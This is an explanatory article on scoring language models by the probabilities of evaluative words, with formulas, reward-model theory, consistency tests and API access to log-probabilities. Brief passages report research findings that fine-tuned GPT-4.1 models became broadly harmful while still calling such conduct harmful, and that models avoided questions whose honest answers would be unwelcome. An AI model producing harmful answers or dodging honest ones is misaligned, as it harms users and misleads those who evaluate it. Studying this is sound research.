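# Token Likelihoods of Evaluative Words as a Measure of Learned Human Preferences

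## What is measured and what "learned preferences" can mean

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Researchers use the probabilities of evaluative words, such as "good", "wrong" or "harmless", to measure how a model rates things. For example, they give the model the unfinished sentence "Comforting a crying child at the playground is" and read off the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. Then they replace "Comforting" with "Mocking" and read the two probabilities again. If "bad" becomes more likely relative to "good", the model's predictions distinguish between two actions that people also judge differently. To conclude from this that the model has learned a human preference and that the probabilities reveal it, researchers must make several assumptions and decide what "learned" and "preference" mean for a system that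 predicts text.

The example comes from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* by Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), who used 227 such pairs to find which internal parts of 14 models produce a moral verdict. A pair stayed in the set only if at least four of five annotators picked the intended version as better. The fixed text around the phrase is called the frame. The main frames open with two sentences, one about a sunny day ending in "good" and one about a flat tire ending in "bad", because a bare "is" would rarely lead to an evaluative word. Liga et al. scored each version by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive words, including "acceptable", "justified" and "right", and subtracting the sum for 14 negative ones. The model's verdict on the pair is the score for comforting minus the score for mocking.

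### From a sentence to a probability

Language models process text as tokens, units that may be a whole word or a part of one. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, divide the computation into two parts. A neural network takes in the tokens so far, x, and produces a long list of numbers, the hidden representation h. A matrix U then converts h into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits, z = Uh, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

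$$P(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probability of "good" depends on the logits of "a", "not", "very" and thousands of other tokens, as well as that of "bad". If the logit of "good" is 5 and that of "bad" is 3, "good" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "bad", whatever the other logits are. The ratio alone does not determine the two probabilities, which could be 0.74 and 0.10, or 0.0074 and 0.0010.

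Researchers often work with log-probabilities, the logarithms of probabilities. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, so the log-probability of the text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

The numbers get their first meaning from training. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, developers adjust the model to minimise the negative log-probability of the training text:

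$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

After this stage, the probability a model assigns to "good" following a phrase is a prediction of how often texts like those in its training data would continue that way. After a phrase about comforting children, "good" appears in such texts partly because people approve of comforting children, but also because parenting manuals are phrased that way and because the word is common.

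### Base models, instruction-tuned models and reward models

A model trained only to predict text is a base model. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and fragments of website text. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, answers the same words in two sentences and stops. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. They first train it on examples of questions with good answers, using the same loss as before, and often then train it on human preferences.

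This second kind of training usually relies on a reward model, which scores a response by how much people would prefer it. To build one, developers take an existing language model and replace its last component. The post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the original component turns the hidden representation into about 50,000 numbers, one for each possible token, while the new one turns it into a single number, the score. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train the model to score the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

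The standard formula for this comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength and sets the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other equal to the first item's share of their combined strength. With the strengths written as exponentials of a reward r, the probability that people prefer the chosen response y_c to the rejected response y_r for a prompt x is

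$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and the loss for one comparison is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

If both responses have the same reward, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response's reward is 2 higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the loss is 2.13. The prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two rewards. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of −7 by itself does not mean that a response is bad.

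The same curve appears in the word measure. If "good" and "bad" were the only two tokens, softmax would give "good" the probability σ(z_good − z_bad). But Bradley–Terry compares two responses, whereas the word measure compares two words after a single item, and developers have not trained the difference between their logits on human choices. Razin and colleagues describe a type of reward model that is closer to the word measure. The model is asked whether a response is good, and its probability for the token "Yes" is the reward. However, developers have trained that probability on human comparisons.

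The untrained version appeals to researchers mainly because it needs little computation and no labels. A single pass over the sentence gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so one item takes about as much computation as generating one token. A reward model, by contrast, can need tens of thousands of labels. One of the training datasets in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) has about 77,000 preferences. The untrained version also works on base models, which answer questions unreliably but complete sentences readily, so researchers can look for preferences before any preference training.

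Some theory also supports the hope. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof that the logits of any next-token predictor define a reward function if the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. That is a strong assumption for text from the open web. The proof also concerns a reward for the tokens a model writes, and it does not establish whether the likelihood of "good" after a description of an action reflects that reward.

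### Three senses of "learned human preferences"

**Knowledge.** A model can carry information about what people approve of. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) looked for this information in four base models, using 2,024 everyday moral judgments from a collection called Norm Bank. When asked for each judgment directly, the smaller of the two Llama models did only slightly better than chance, even with a highly optimised prompt. The researchers then used an algorithm that searches, without any human labels, for the set of true-or-false labels that the model can best predict from one another. These labels matched the human judgments at least 81% of the time in all four models, so the smaller Llama model had information that direct prompting had failed to bring out. Similarly, a model that has the knowledge may still do poorly on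 the word measure because of how it is asked.

Before preference training, models also seem to contain information about which of two responses people prefer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compares reward models trained on labels generated by its algorithm with those trained on human labels. With 5,000 unlabelled examples for the algorithm to label, the reward model built on Claude 4 Sonnet beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, compared with 15.2% for the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larger sets of high-quality human labels could still give better results, because the algorithm can only use what the model already contains.

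**Disposition.** A model can also tend to choose or write in line with what people approve of. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define a preference as a stable disposition to choose. They required each of 20 models to carry out the tasks it chose, so the choices were revealed preferences rather than stated ones, which have no consequences for the model. The probability of "good" after a phrase is closer to a stated preference. Their results also show why a disposition need not be a human preference. The models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and preferred questions modelled on their own free writing to every category of question written by people. Wang and colleagues could not trace many of these tendencies to any training objective.

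It can also be unclear whose disposition is being measured. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the preferences a model expresses belong to the persona it adopts. A base model may continue a sentence in the voice of almost any author, and further training makes the helpful assistant the default persona.

**Absorbed training signal.** The phrase can finally refer to whatever human comparisons changed in a model. Here the natural measure is a difference between two models, one from before preference training and one from after it. Razin and colleagues give the usual formula for the implicit reward of a response:

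$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}$$

where β is a fixed positive number. A base model has absorbed no such signal, so any sensible verdicts it gives must come from ordinary text. Nor does a reward model contain the signal in pure form: Christian and colleagues found that reward models with identical preference data still favour different values depending on the language model underneath.

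A model can know what people call wrong and still be disposed to do it. A model trained to insult its users may still give "wrong" a high probability after "Insulting a stranger is", because insulting people and predicting how a sentence about insults ends are different tasks. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced something close to this case. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with incorrect answers, which made the models' behaviour harmful far beyond trivia. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 0.07 to 0.71. The models' ratings of themselves on traits such as harmless or harmful also rose, from near zero to 0.62. The models still applied the word "harmful" to conduct that people would call harmful, and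 they went on producing it. However, the training may simply have made the models pick the darker option whatever the question, and the self-ratings alone cannot exclude this explanation.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) avoids that difficulty by using ordinary models and everyday dilemmas from Reddit. When four models were asked which of four actions fits a named value, they chose correctly 88.7% of the time. But across ten models, the values declared in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values behind the actions chosen in the dilemmas. The correlation for 47 human participants was 0.41, so the weak correlation is not unique to models. A test of how well a model recognises values may therefore be a poor measure of what it will choose.

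### The inference in seven premises

To get from the probability of "good" to a claim about learned human preferences, a researcher has to rely on the following premises.

1. **The probability is a well-defined score.** The model, the item and the frame fix one number, and reasonable choices about how to compute it do not reverse the result.
2. **The words carry the intended meaning.** "Good" has to express approval of the action. It must not merely open a phrase such as "good exercise" or "good for business".
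3. **The score reflects the item and not the word.** A model may favour one answer word whatever comes before it. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) describes a check for a similar bias. The study tests whether models prefer whichever of two sentences fits a given background. The researchers also ran every item without the background, which exposes a leaning towards one of the sentences that does not depend on context. Removing the item from a frame could expose a leaning towards "good" or "bad" in the same way.
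4. **The score agrees with human judgments.** Items that people rate higher should receive higher scores, including items on which the answer is less obvious than it is for mocking a child.
5. **The score agrees with trained reward models.** These models learn from human comparisons directly, but they are imperfect standards. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that they align with an independent ranking by internet users and also that they have biases of their own.
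6. **The score responds to preferences known to be there.** Researchers can install a preference by training and then see whether a measure finds it. For *The Value Axis* (2026), they trained 50 models to pick one particular word over random alternatives. The measure they tested was a direction in the models' internal activity, but the same design would suit word probabilities.
7. **The score predicts text and behaviour.** A model that gives "harmful" a high probability after a description of an act should be less inclined to recommend or perform that act, although probabilities and written text can diverge.

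If premise 1, 2 or 3 fails, a correlation with anything else is hard to interpret, because a common word or a stray phrase could have produced it. The other four premises support different conclusions. Agreement with human judgments is evidence that the model knows those judgments. Agreement with reward models is evidence about the preference signal the model absorbed in training, though in a base model it can only show that ordinary text already contained similar information. Training a chosen preference into a model is the cleanest test of whether the score changes when a preference changes, since the researchers know the right answer in advance. Only the premise about text and behaviour directly concerns how a model tends to act, so a high correlation with moral ratings in a base model is not yet evidence of how an assistant built on it will act.

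## Turning word probabilities into a preference score

To give an item a single score, a researcher has to choose which token probabilities to use and how to combine them. Researchers use several formulas, and two of them can rank the same pair of actions in opposite orders.

### The formulas

Let P₊ be the probability of the positive answer word, such as "good", and P₋ the probability of the negative one, such as "bad". The simplest score is P₊ alone. Because it ignores P₋, a low score may mean either that the model predicts disapproval or that it predicts a sentence with no verdict.

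The log-odds score uses both words:

$$L = \log P_+ - \log P_- = z_+ - z_-$$

The softmax denominator cancels, so the score is the difference between the two logits. A score of 0 means the two words are equally likely, and every additional 0.69 doubles the odds in favour of "good".

A third option is the difference of probabilities:

$$D = P_+ - P_-$$

Liga and colleagues used this type of score, with sums over several words in place of single probabilities.

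Researchers can also discard all other tokens and rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The positive word's share is then

$$S = \frac{P_+}{P_+ + P_-} = \sigma(L)$$

where σ is the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The share always ranks items in the same order as the log-odds score, but it squeezes high values together. Log-odds of 3 and 6 become shares of 0.953 and 0.998.

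Some frames ask for a rating, for example from 1 to 5. The score is then the average rating, with each rating k weighted by its probability:

$$\bar{k} = \frac{\sum_k k\,P(k)}{\sum_k P(k)}$$

Suppose the ratings 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 falls on other tokens. The weighted sum is 3.05, and dividing it by the ratings' total probability of 0.80 gives an average of 3.81. A researcher who took only the most likely rating would record a 4. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. It also hides disagreement, since an even split between 1 and 5 gives the same average as putting all the probability on 3.

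### How two formulas can disagree

In an invented example, "good" has a probability of 0.12 and "bad" 0.03 after action A. After action C, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.002.

| | Action A | Action C | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(good) | 0.12 | 0.02 | A |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.018 | A |
| Log-odds score | 1.39 | 2.30 | C |
| Share | 0.80 | 0.91 | C |
| Answer mass | 0.15 | 0.022 | A |

The last row explains the disagreement. Answer mass is the total probability that falls on the answer words, here P₊ + P₋. With M for the answer mass, the difference can be rewritten as

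$$D = M\,(2S - 1)$$

The difference is 0.15 × 0.60 for action A and 0.022 × 0.82 for action C. The first factor is the probability that the model produces either word, and the second measures how strongly it favours "good" when it does. The model favours "good" by 10 to 1 after action C and by only 4 to 1 after action A, but action A has the larger difference because the model is about seven times as likely to produce one of the two words after it.

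Answer mass can vary for reasons unrelated to approval. A phrase about helping a neighbour may often be followed by "good" or "kind", while a phrase about filing a tax return may be followed by "required" or "due". The log-odds score removes this influence, so it is better for comparing unlike items. However, when the answer mass is small, a slight change in probability can change the score a lot. If P(bad) after action C rose from 0.002 to 0.006, the log-odds score would fall from 2.30 to 1.20, and action C would drop below action A. The same rise of 0.004 after action A would lower its score only from 1.39 to 1.26. A log-odds score is therefore much easier to judge when the answer mass is reported with it.

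### A comparison with human judgments

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) checked whether the choice of formula matters in practice, using 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers damage to car accessories, and a driver claims for a GPS unit damaged in an accident. An earlier study had collected about 30 human judgments per dispute on whether the policy covers the loss. Purushothama and colleagues gave 15 models the same disputes with a question that ended in "yes or no" and a cue for the final answer. They then added the next-token probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", and did the same for "no".

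They compared four scores with the proportion of people who said that the policy covers the loss: the probability of "covered" alone, the difference, the share, and the difference divided by the answer mass. They measured fit with R², the fraction of the variation in human judgments explained by a straight-line fit to the scores. For GPT-4, R² was 0.60 with all four scores. For the instruction-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.53. For the base version of that model, it was 0.21 with the probability of "covered" alone and 0.25 or 0.26 with the others. These figures are for the question wording that gave each model its best fit.

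The comparison is slightly narrower than it looks because the difference divided by the answer mass equals 2S − 1, so it must fit a straight line exactly as well as the share S does. The wording of the question probably explains the near-tie among the other formulas. Asking for "yes or no" tends to concentrate probability on those words, and if the answer mass is about the same for every item, the difference and the share rank the items alike. An open frame such as "[action] is" does not concentrate probability on two words in this way, so the result may not carry over to it.

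Purushothama and colleagues chose the difference for their main analysis. Some probability always remains on other tokens, so a low probability of "covered" does not imply a high probability of "not covered". The difference can show a lean towards either answer, with 0 as the midpoint. But their data show that 0 need not be neutral. On the best-fitting line for GPT-4, the difference was −0.25 where people were evenly split, so the model leaned towards "not covered". The word prior may cause part of a lean like this, in which case a prior correction would remove that part.

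Rewording the question had a much larger effect than changing the formula. The researchers asked about every dispute in nine ways, for example by reversing "yes or no", adding "not", or asking whether the model disagreed with a statement. Across 2,070 combinations of 15 models and 138 disputes, the model reached the same verdict under all nine wordings in only 9. Some wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees with a negative statement, were hard even for people. But after the researchers set aside the four wordings that most often produced a verdict different from the rest, a model's verdicts under the other five still all agreed in only about a third of cases. Premise 1, that reasonable choices do not reverse the result, is therefore threatened more by the wording of the question than by the formula, at least for questions of this type.

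### Reading logits as utilities

An argument from economic theory also supports the log-odds score. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and a person chooses the option with the highest total. The shocks explain why someone who faces the same choice twice may choose differently. Economists normally see only the choices and infer the utilities from them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, argue that researchers can read a language model's utilities directly because they are the logits.

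Their starting point is an exact equivalence. Let u_i be the logit of token i, and let τ be the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of the next token more or less random. Give each token the total

$$U_i = u_i + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

where the shocks ε are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that token i has the highest total is then exactly its softmax probability at temperature τ.

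The proof begins by holding the shock of token i fixed. Token i wins if the shock of every other token j stays below ε_i + (u_i − u_j)/τ. The shocks are independent, so the probability of this is a product with one factor for each other token. Averaging the product over all values of ε_i and substituting t = e^(−ε_i) leaves a simple integral:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}$$

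The result, 1/K, is the softmax formula. In this formula, halving the temperature τ doubles every log-odds score. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 1, so only the order of the logits matters.

This equivalence holds for any set of logits. After "The capital of France is", the logit of "Paris" is a utility in the same formal sense, although it reflects a fact and not a preference. To connect logits to preferences, Buchanan and Foster add an assumption:

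$$u_i(x) = \kappa V_i(x) + \zeta(x)$$

Here V_i(x) is the value of answer i given the prompt x. The positive number κ converts value into logits and must be the same for every prompt. The term ζ(x) may vary between prompts, but it must be the same for every token within a prompt so that it cancels in the difference between two logits.

A model's design guarantees neither condition. A token can have a high logit because it is common or because it names the first option in a list. This advantage is specific to that token, so it does not cancel. A change in wording could also stretch or shrink all the gaps, which would change κ.

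The assumption is even more demanding for evaluative words. Buchanan and Foster compare two options that appear in the same prompt under the labels A and B, whereas the word measure compares the scores of actions in separate prompts. A constant advantage for "good" over "bad" shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the advantage depends on the preceding phrase, the ranking may change even though the model's valuation of the actions has not.

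### Six tests of consistency

Buchanan and Foster tested whether logits behave like utilities in twelve models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. They asked each model to choose between two investment portfolios, described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model's next token was its choice. For the seven models with public weights, they read the logits and combined all tokens that spell the same label, such as the seven tokens for A in the Llama 3.1 vocabulary. For most tests on the five proprietary models, they estimated the probabilities from repeated answers.

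The six tests correspond to standard conditions in the theory of choice, and each gives an index from 0 to 1. All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and on continuity. Their scores on the other four tests were as follows.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
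| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
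| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

Completeness, another name for answer mass, is the probability that the answer is one of the permitted labels. It was close to 1 for most models, but the larger Llama model put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens even though the prompt asked for only A or B.

Reflexivity requires a model to treat identical options equally. Both labels describe the same portfolio, so each should receive half of the total probability assigned to the two labels. The index is 1 − |p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two labels. A value of 0.836 corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42, and a value of 0.072 to one of about 96 to 4. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, mostly because they strongly favoured one position.

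To keep this position bias out of the remaining tests, the researchers presented each pair of portfolios in both orders and took half the difference between the two logit gaps. Suppose being listed first adds 2 to the gap and the model's preference for one portfolio shifts it by 1. The gap is then 2 + 1 = 3 when the preferred portfolio is listed first and 2 − 1 = 1 when it is listed second. Half the difference is 1, the part due to the preference.

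Monotonicity requires the model to give a portfolio more probability than the alternative if it has a higher return and lower risk. Transitivity requires a model that ranks a above b and b above c in separate prompts to also rank a above c. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lowest on transitivity, and all the others scored at least 0.957.

To test continuity, the researchers start with a portfolio that the model ranks below a reference portfolio and change it step by step into one that the model ranks above the reference. The log-odds should pass through 0 on the way. This test is easy to pass because the two ends lie on opposite sides of the reference. A model fails only if the log-odds change sign outside the steps that the researchers tried, so a sudden jump in the middle would still count as a pass.

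Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that the odds between two portfolios stay the same when the prompt adds a third that is clearly worse than both. An index of 0.920 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and an index of 0.122 to a factor of about 15. Softmax alone cannot cause this failure, because the odds between two tokens depend only on their own logits, so the third portfolio must have changed the logits of the first two. Buchanan and Foster suggest that this failure and position bias are closely related, but their reflexivity and independence indices correlate at only about 0.24 across the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, has a reflexivity of 0.000 and an independence index of 0.802.

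### Stable order and unstable intensity

The models were therefore much more consistent about which portfolio ranks higher than about how much higher it ranks. Irrelevant features of the prompt moved the log-odds, but usually didn't change their sign unless the two options were close in value. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same position in both orders, which meant that position rather than content decided the outcome. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those in which the two portfolios were about equal in estimated value.

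If evaluative words behave similarly, the scores are fairly reliable for ranking comforting a child above mocking one, but not for ordering two actions with nearly equal scores or for showing that approval of one action is twice as strong as approval of another.

Even the order can change with the wording. The researchers fitted each model's choices with a formula that values a portfolio at its expected return minus β times a measure of risk, so a larger β means more caution. When they repeated the experiment with two other wordings, monotonicity stayed perfect and transitivity stayed at 0.89 or above. But β for the smaller Llama model fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 in one of them, which implies almost no aversion to risk. For Ministral 3 it fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 in both new wordings, while for Gemma 4 it stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Different values of β imply different rankings for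 some pairs of portfolios, so a model can be consistent within each wording and still reverse some choices between wordings.

Estimates of κ ranged from 0.039 for the smaller Llama model to 1.482 for Gemma 4, so the same difference in value produced a logit gap nearly forty times as large in Gemma 4. A log-odds score of 2 in one model and 1 in another therefore does not mean that the first has a stronger preference. Within Qwen 3 (8B), κ fell from 0.31 to 0.19 in one of the new wordings, contrary to the assumption that it is the same for every prompt. The approach still has practical value, and it recovered a risk attitude that the researchers had trained into a model.

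### Access to log-probabilities

A researcher who runs an open-weight model can read the logit of every token. With a proprietary model, the researcher can see only what the company's API returns, and in 2026 the APIs for the newest models often return no token probabilities.

OpenAI's interface provides log-probabilities for some models, although Buchanan and Foster report that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's does. Purushothama and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to obtain them for GPT-4. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, describes a setting that returns up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. If an answer word falls outside the top 20, the researcher knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the twentieth token, which gives an upper limit but no score.

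With newer OpenAI models, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they turn reasoning off, according to the company's *Using GPT-6*. They can turn it off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so log-probabilities are unavailable for the company's most capable model. The feature has also been unreliable. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who tested several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning off could get the log-probability of the token that the model produced. On most of those models, however, they got a server error when they requested two or more alternatives, which a score comparing "good" with "bad" requires.

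Google has moved in the same direction. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users quote an error message that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature, although it had worked until that day.

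Turning reasoning off to obtain word probabilities may change what they measure, because a score from the first token describes the model's immediate answer, which may differ from its answer after reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster had four models explain themselves before choosing, the estimate of β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for the smaller Llama model and rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097 for Gemma 2.

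If an interface returns only text, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. This works best when the answer mass is high. Buchanan and Foster used 20 to 50 repetitions per question in most of their sampled tests, which is reasonable when nearly every answer is A or B. For the invented action C, the probability of "bad" is 0.002, so 50 repetitions would contain no "bad" about 90% of the time, and the log-odds score would be undefined. Even 5,000 repetitions would produce only about ten "bad" answers and a standard error of 0.33 on a score of 2.30.

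Researchers can reduce the number of repetitions needed if the interface lets them adjust token logits. OpenAI documents a setting that adds a chosen amount to the logits of particular tokens before the model picks one. Adding the same large amount to "good" and "bad" leaves the gap between their logits unchanged but moves nearly all the probability onto the two words. For action C, 50 repetitions would then give about 45 cases of "good" and 5 of "bad". The researcher would have to estimate the answer mass separately, because these repetitions would no longer show it.

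Sampling also requires control over how the model picks tokens. Buchanan and Foster set the temperature to 1 and sampled from the whole vocabulary, because many interfaces can cut off unlikely tokens before sampling, which would remove rare answer words. GPT-6 models do not accept either setting when reasoning is on.

Repeated sampling works better for estimating one overall tendency than for scoring single items. For each proprietary model, Buchanan and Foster pooled about 16,000 answers to 800 prompts and estimated β with standard errors that round to 0.000. The number of repetitions needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/κ², so a model with half the κ needs four times as many. Repetitions provide the most information on questions where the model is nearly undecided, and almost none on questions it answers the same way every time. Buchanan and Foster did not measure any model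 both from its logits and from samples, so their results don't directly show how closely the two methods agree.

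## Which words to measure and what they mean to a model

The formulas for a preference score do not specify which words to measure. Two researchers who use the same model, items and formula may rank the items differently if one measures "good" against "bad" and the other "permissible" against "forbidden". Premise 2 requires the answer words to express the kind of approval the researcher has in mind. Whether they do depends partly on the choice of tokens, word lists and frames, and partly on the model, which may not separate moral goodness from good luck, good manners or good grammar.

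### One word, a pair or a list

A score that uses "good" alone misses approval expressed with "fine" or "acceptable", since synonyms split the probability of a single verdict. To reduce this problem, Liga and colleagues add up the probabilities of 14 positive words and, separately, those of 14 negative words. Eight of the positive words are paired with direct opposites: good/bad, right/wrong, correct/incorrect, moral/immoral, ethical/unethical, acceptable/unacceptable, appropriate/inappropriate and proper/improper. The other positive words are "okay", "fine", "great", "sensible", "justified" and "permissible", and the other negative words are "awful", "terrible", "poor", "foolish", "unjust" and "forbidden". The list includes "unjust" but not "just", which would often mean "only" after "is".

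However, combining different words makes the score's meaning vaguer. "Permissible" is weaker praise than "great", and "sensible" concerns prudence more than morality. Adding probabilities also gives the most common words the most influence. In an invented example, a model gives "good" a probability of 0.12 and "bad" 0.03 after a phrase about a profitable trick, but "ethical" only 0.001 and "unethical" 0.004. The log-odds score for the summed probabilities is log(0.121/0.034), or 1.27, close to the 1.39 for "good" and "bad" alone. Averaging the log-odds scores of the two pairs instead gives 0, because "good" is four times as likely as "bad" and "unethical" is four times as likely as "ethical". A sum is therefore suitable for measuring whether a text leans towards approval of any kind, while separate pairs can show that the trick counts as good in one way and bad in another.

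Researchers can also build lists automatically. *kNN-Prompt* (2022) grouped each answer word with its five nearest neighbours in a table of word similarities and its synonyms from a database, and added up the probabilities of the group. Researchers should check such lists of evaluative words by hand, because antonyms occur in similar sentences and the neighbours of "good" may include "bad". *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023) used synonyms more strictly. It asked models to sort texts into categories and replaced category names with synonyms, for example "offensive" with "hateful", "toxic" or "abusive". In one variant, it accepted a label only if the model chose it under every synonym. The same rule would work for word probabilities. If one action ranks above another under "good"/"bad" but not under "acceptable"/"unacceptable", the ranking depends on the choice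 of words.

In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) used data to choose which word to measure. To score a robot's progress on a task, they gave a model that processes video and text a recording of the robot, a statement that the robot completes the task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The score is the log-probability of "True" as the next token. To choose this word, they compared each token's average probability at the end of successful and failed attempts, and "True" showed the largest gap. It is also a single token in the models they tested. Choosing a word this way requires no training, but it does require examples with known outcomes. If a researcher picks the best of many words and then tests it on the same examples, the test will overstate how well the word works.

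With the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.94 with the order of moments in successful recordings. The correlation was 0.32 when the same model wrote its progress estimates as numbers, and 0.86 for a reward model trained for robotics. A score that simply rose with the length of the video would also do well on this test, so Chen and colleagues paired videos with the wrong instructions. The average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, about a 29-fold drop in probability.

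The score used to tell successful attempts from failed ones combined the rise in the log-odds of "True" against "False" over the video with the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" for the whole video. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a random successful attempt scored higher than a random failed one about 94% of the time, compared with 93% for the trained reward model.

"True" and "Yes" only confirm a statement, so the evaluation has to come from the statement itself, as in "This action is harmful. True or false?" This lets a researcher state the intended standard precisely, but the model has to take the statement into account when it answers.

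### Early experiments with label words

Researchers in text classification had already dealt with the same choice, and they call the chosen words label words. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) sorted film reviews into positive and negative ones. They placed "It was" and a blank after each review, and trained a model to fill the blank with one word for positive reviews and another for negative ones. They used only 16 training reviews of each kind.

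| Word for positive / negative | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| great / terrible | 92.7 | 0.9 |
| good / bad | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| cat / dog | 91.5 | 1.4 |
| dog / cat | 86.2 | 5.4 |
| terrible / great | 83.2 | 6.9 |

The reversed pair did worst, so 32 examples were not enough to fully override the words' original meanings. But "cat" and "dog" did nearly as well as "good" and "bad", because training can attach almost any word to a category. High accuracy after training is therefore weak evidence that a word meant the right thing beforehand. The untrained measure has no training to correct for a poor choice of words, and a score of "cat" minus "dog" would not show whether a review was positive. Gao and colleagues also tried several words per category and found no significant gain, but they had again trained their models on the task.

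Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, varied the frame as well as the words. They tested more than 30 frames and 13 sets of answer words on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some frames contained the right question, while others contained a question about whether the text was sports news, or a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long. With a few training examples, models learned as quickly with irrelevant frames as with proper instructions, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The choice of answer words mattered much more than the meaning of the instructions.

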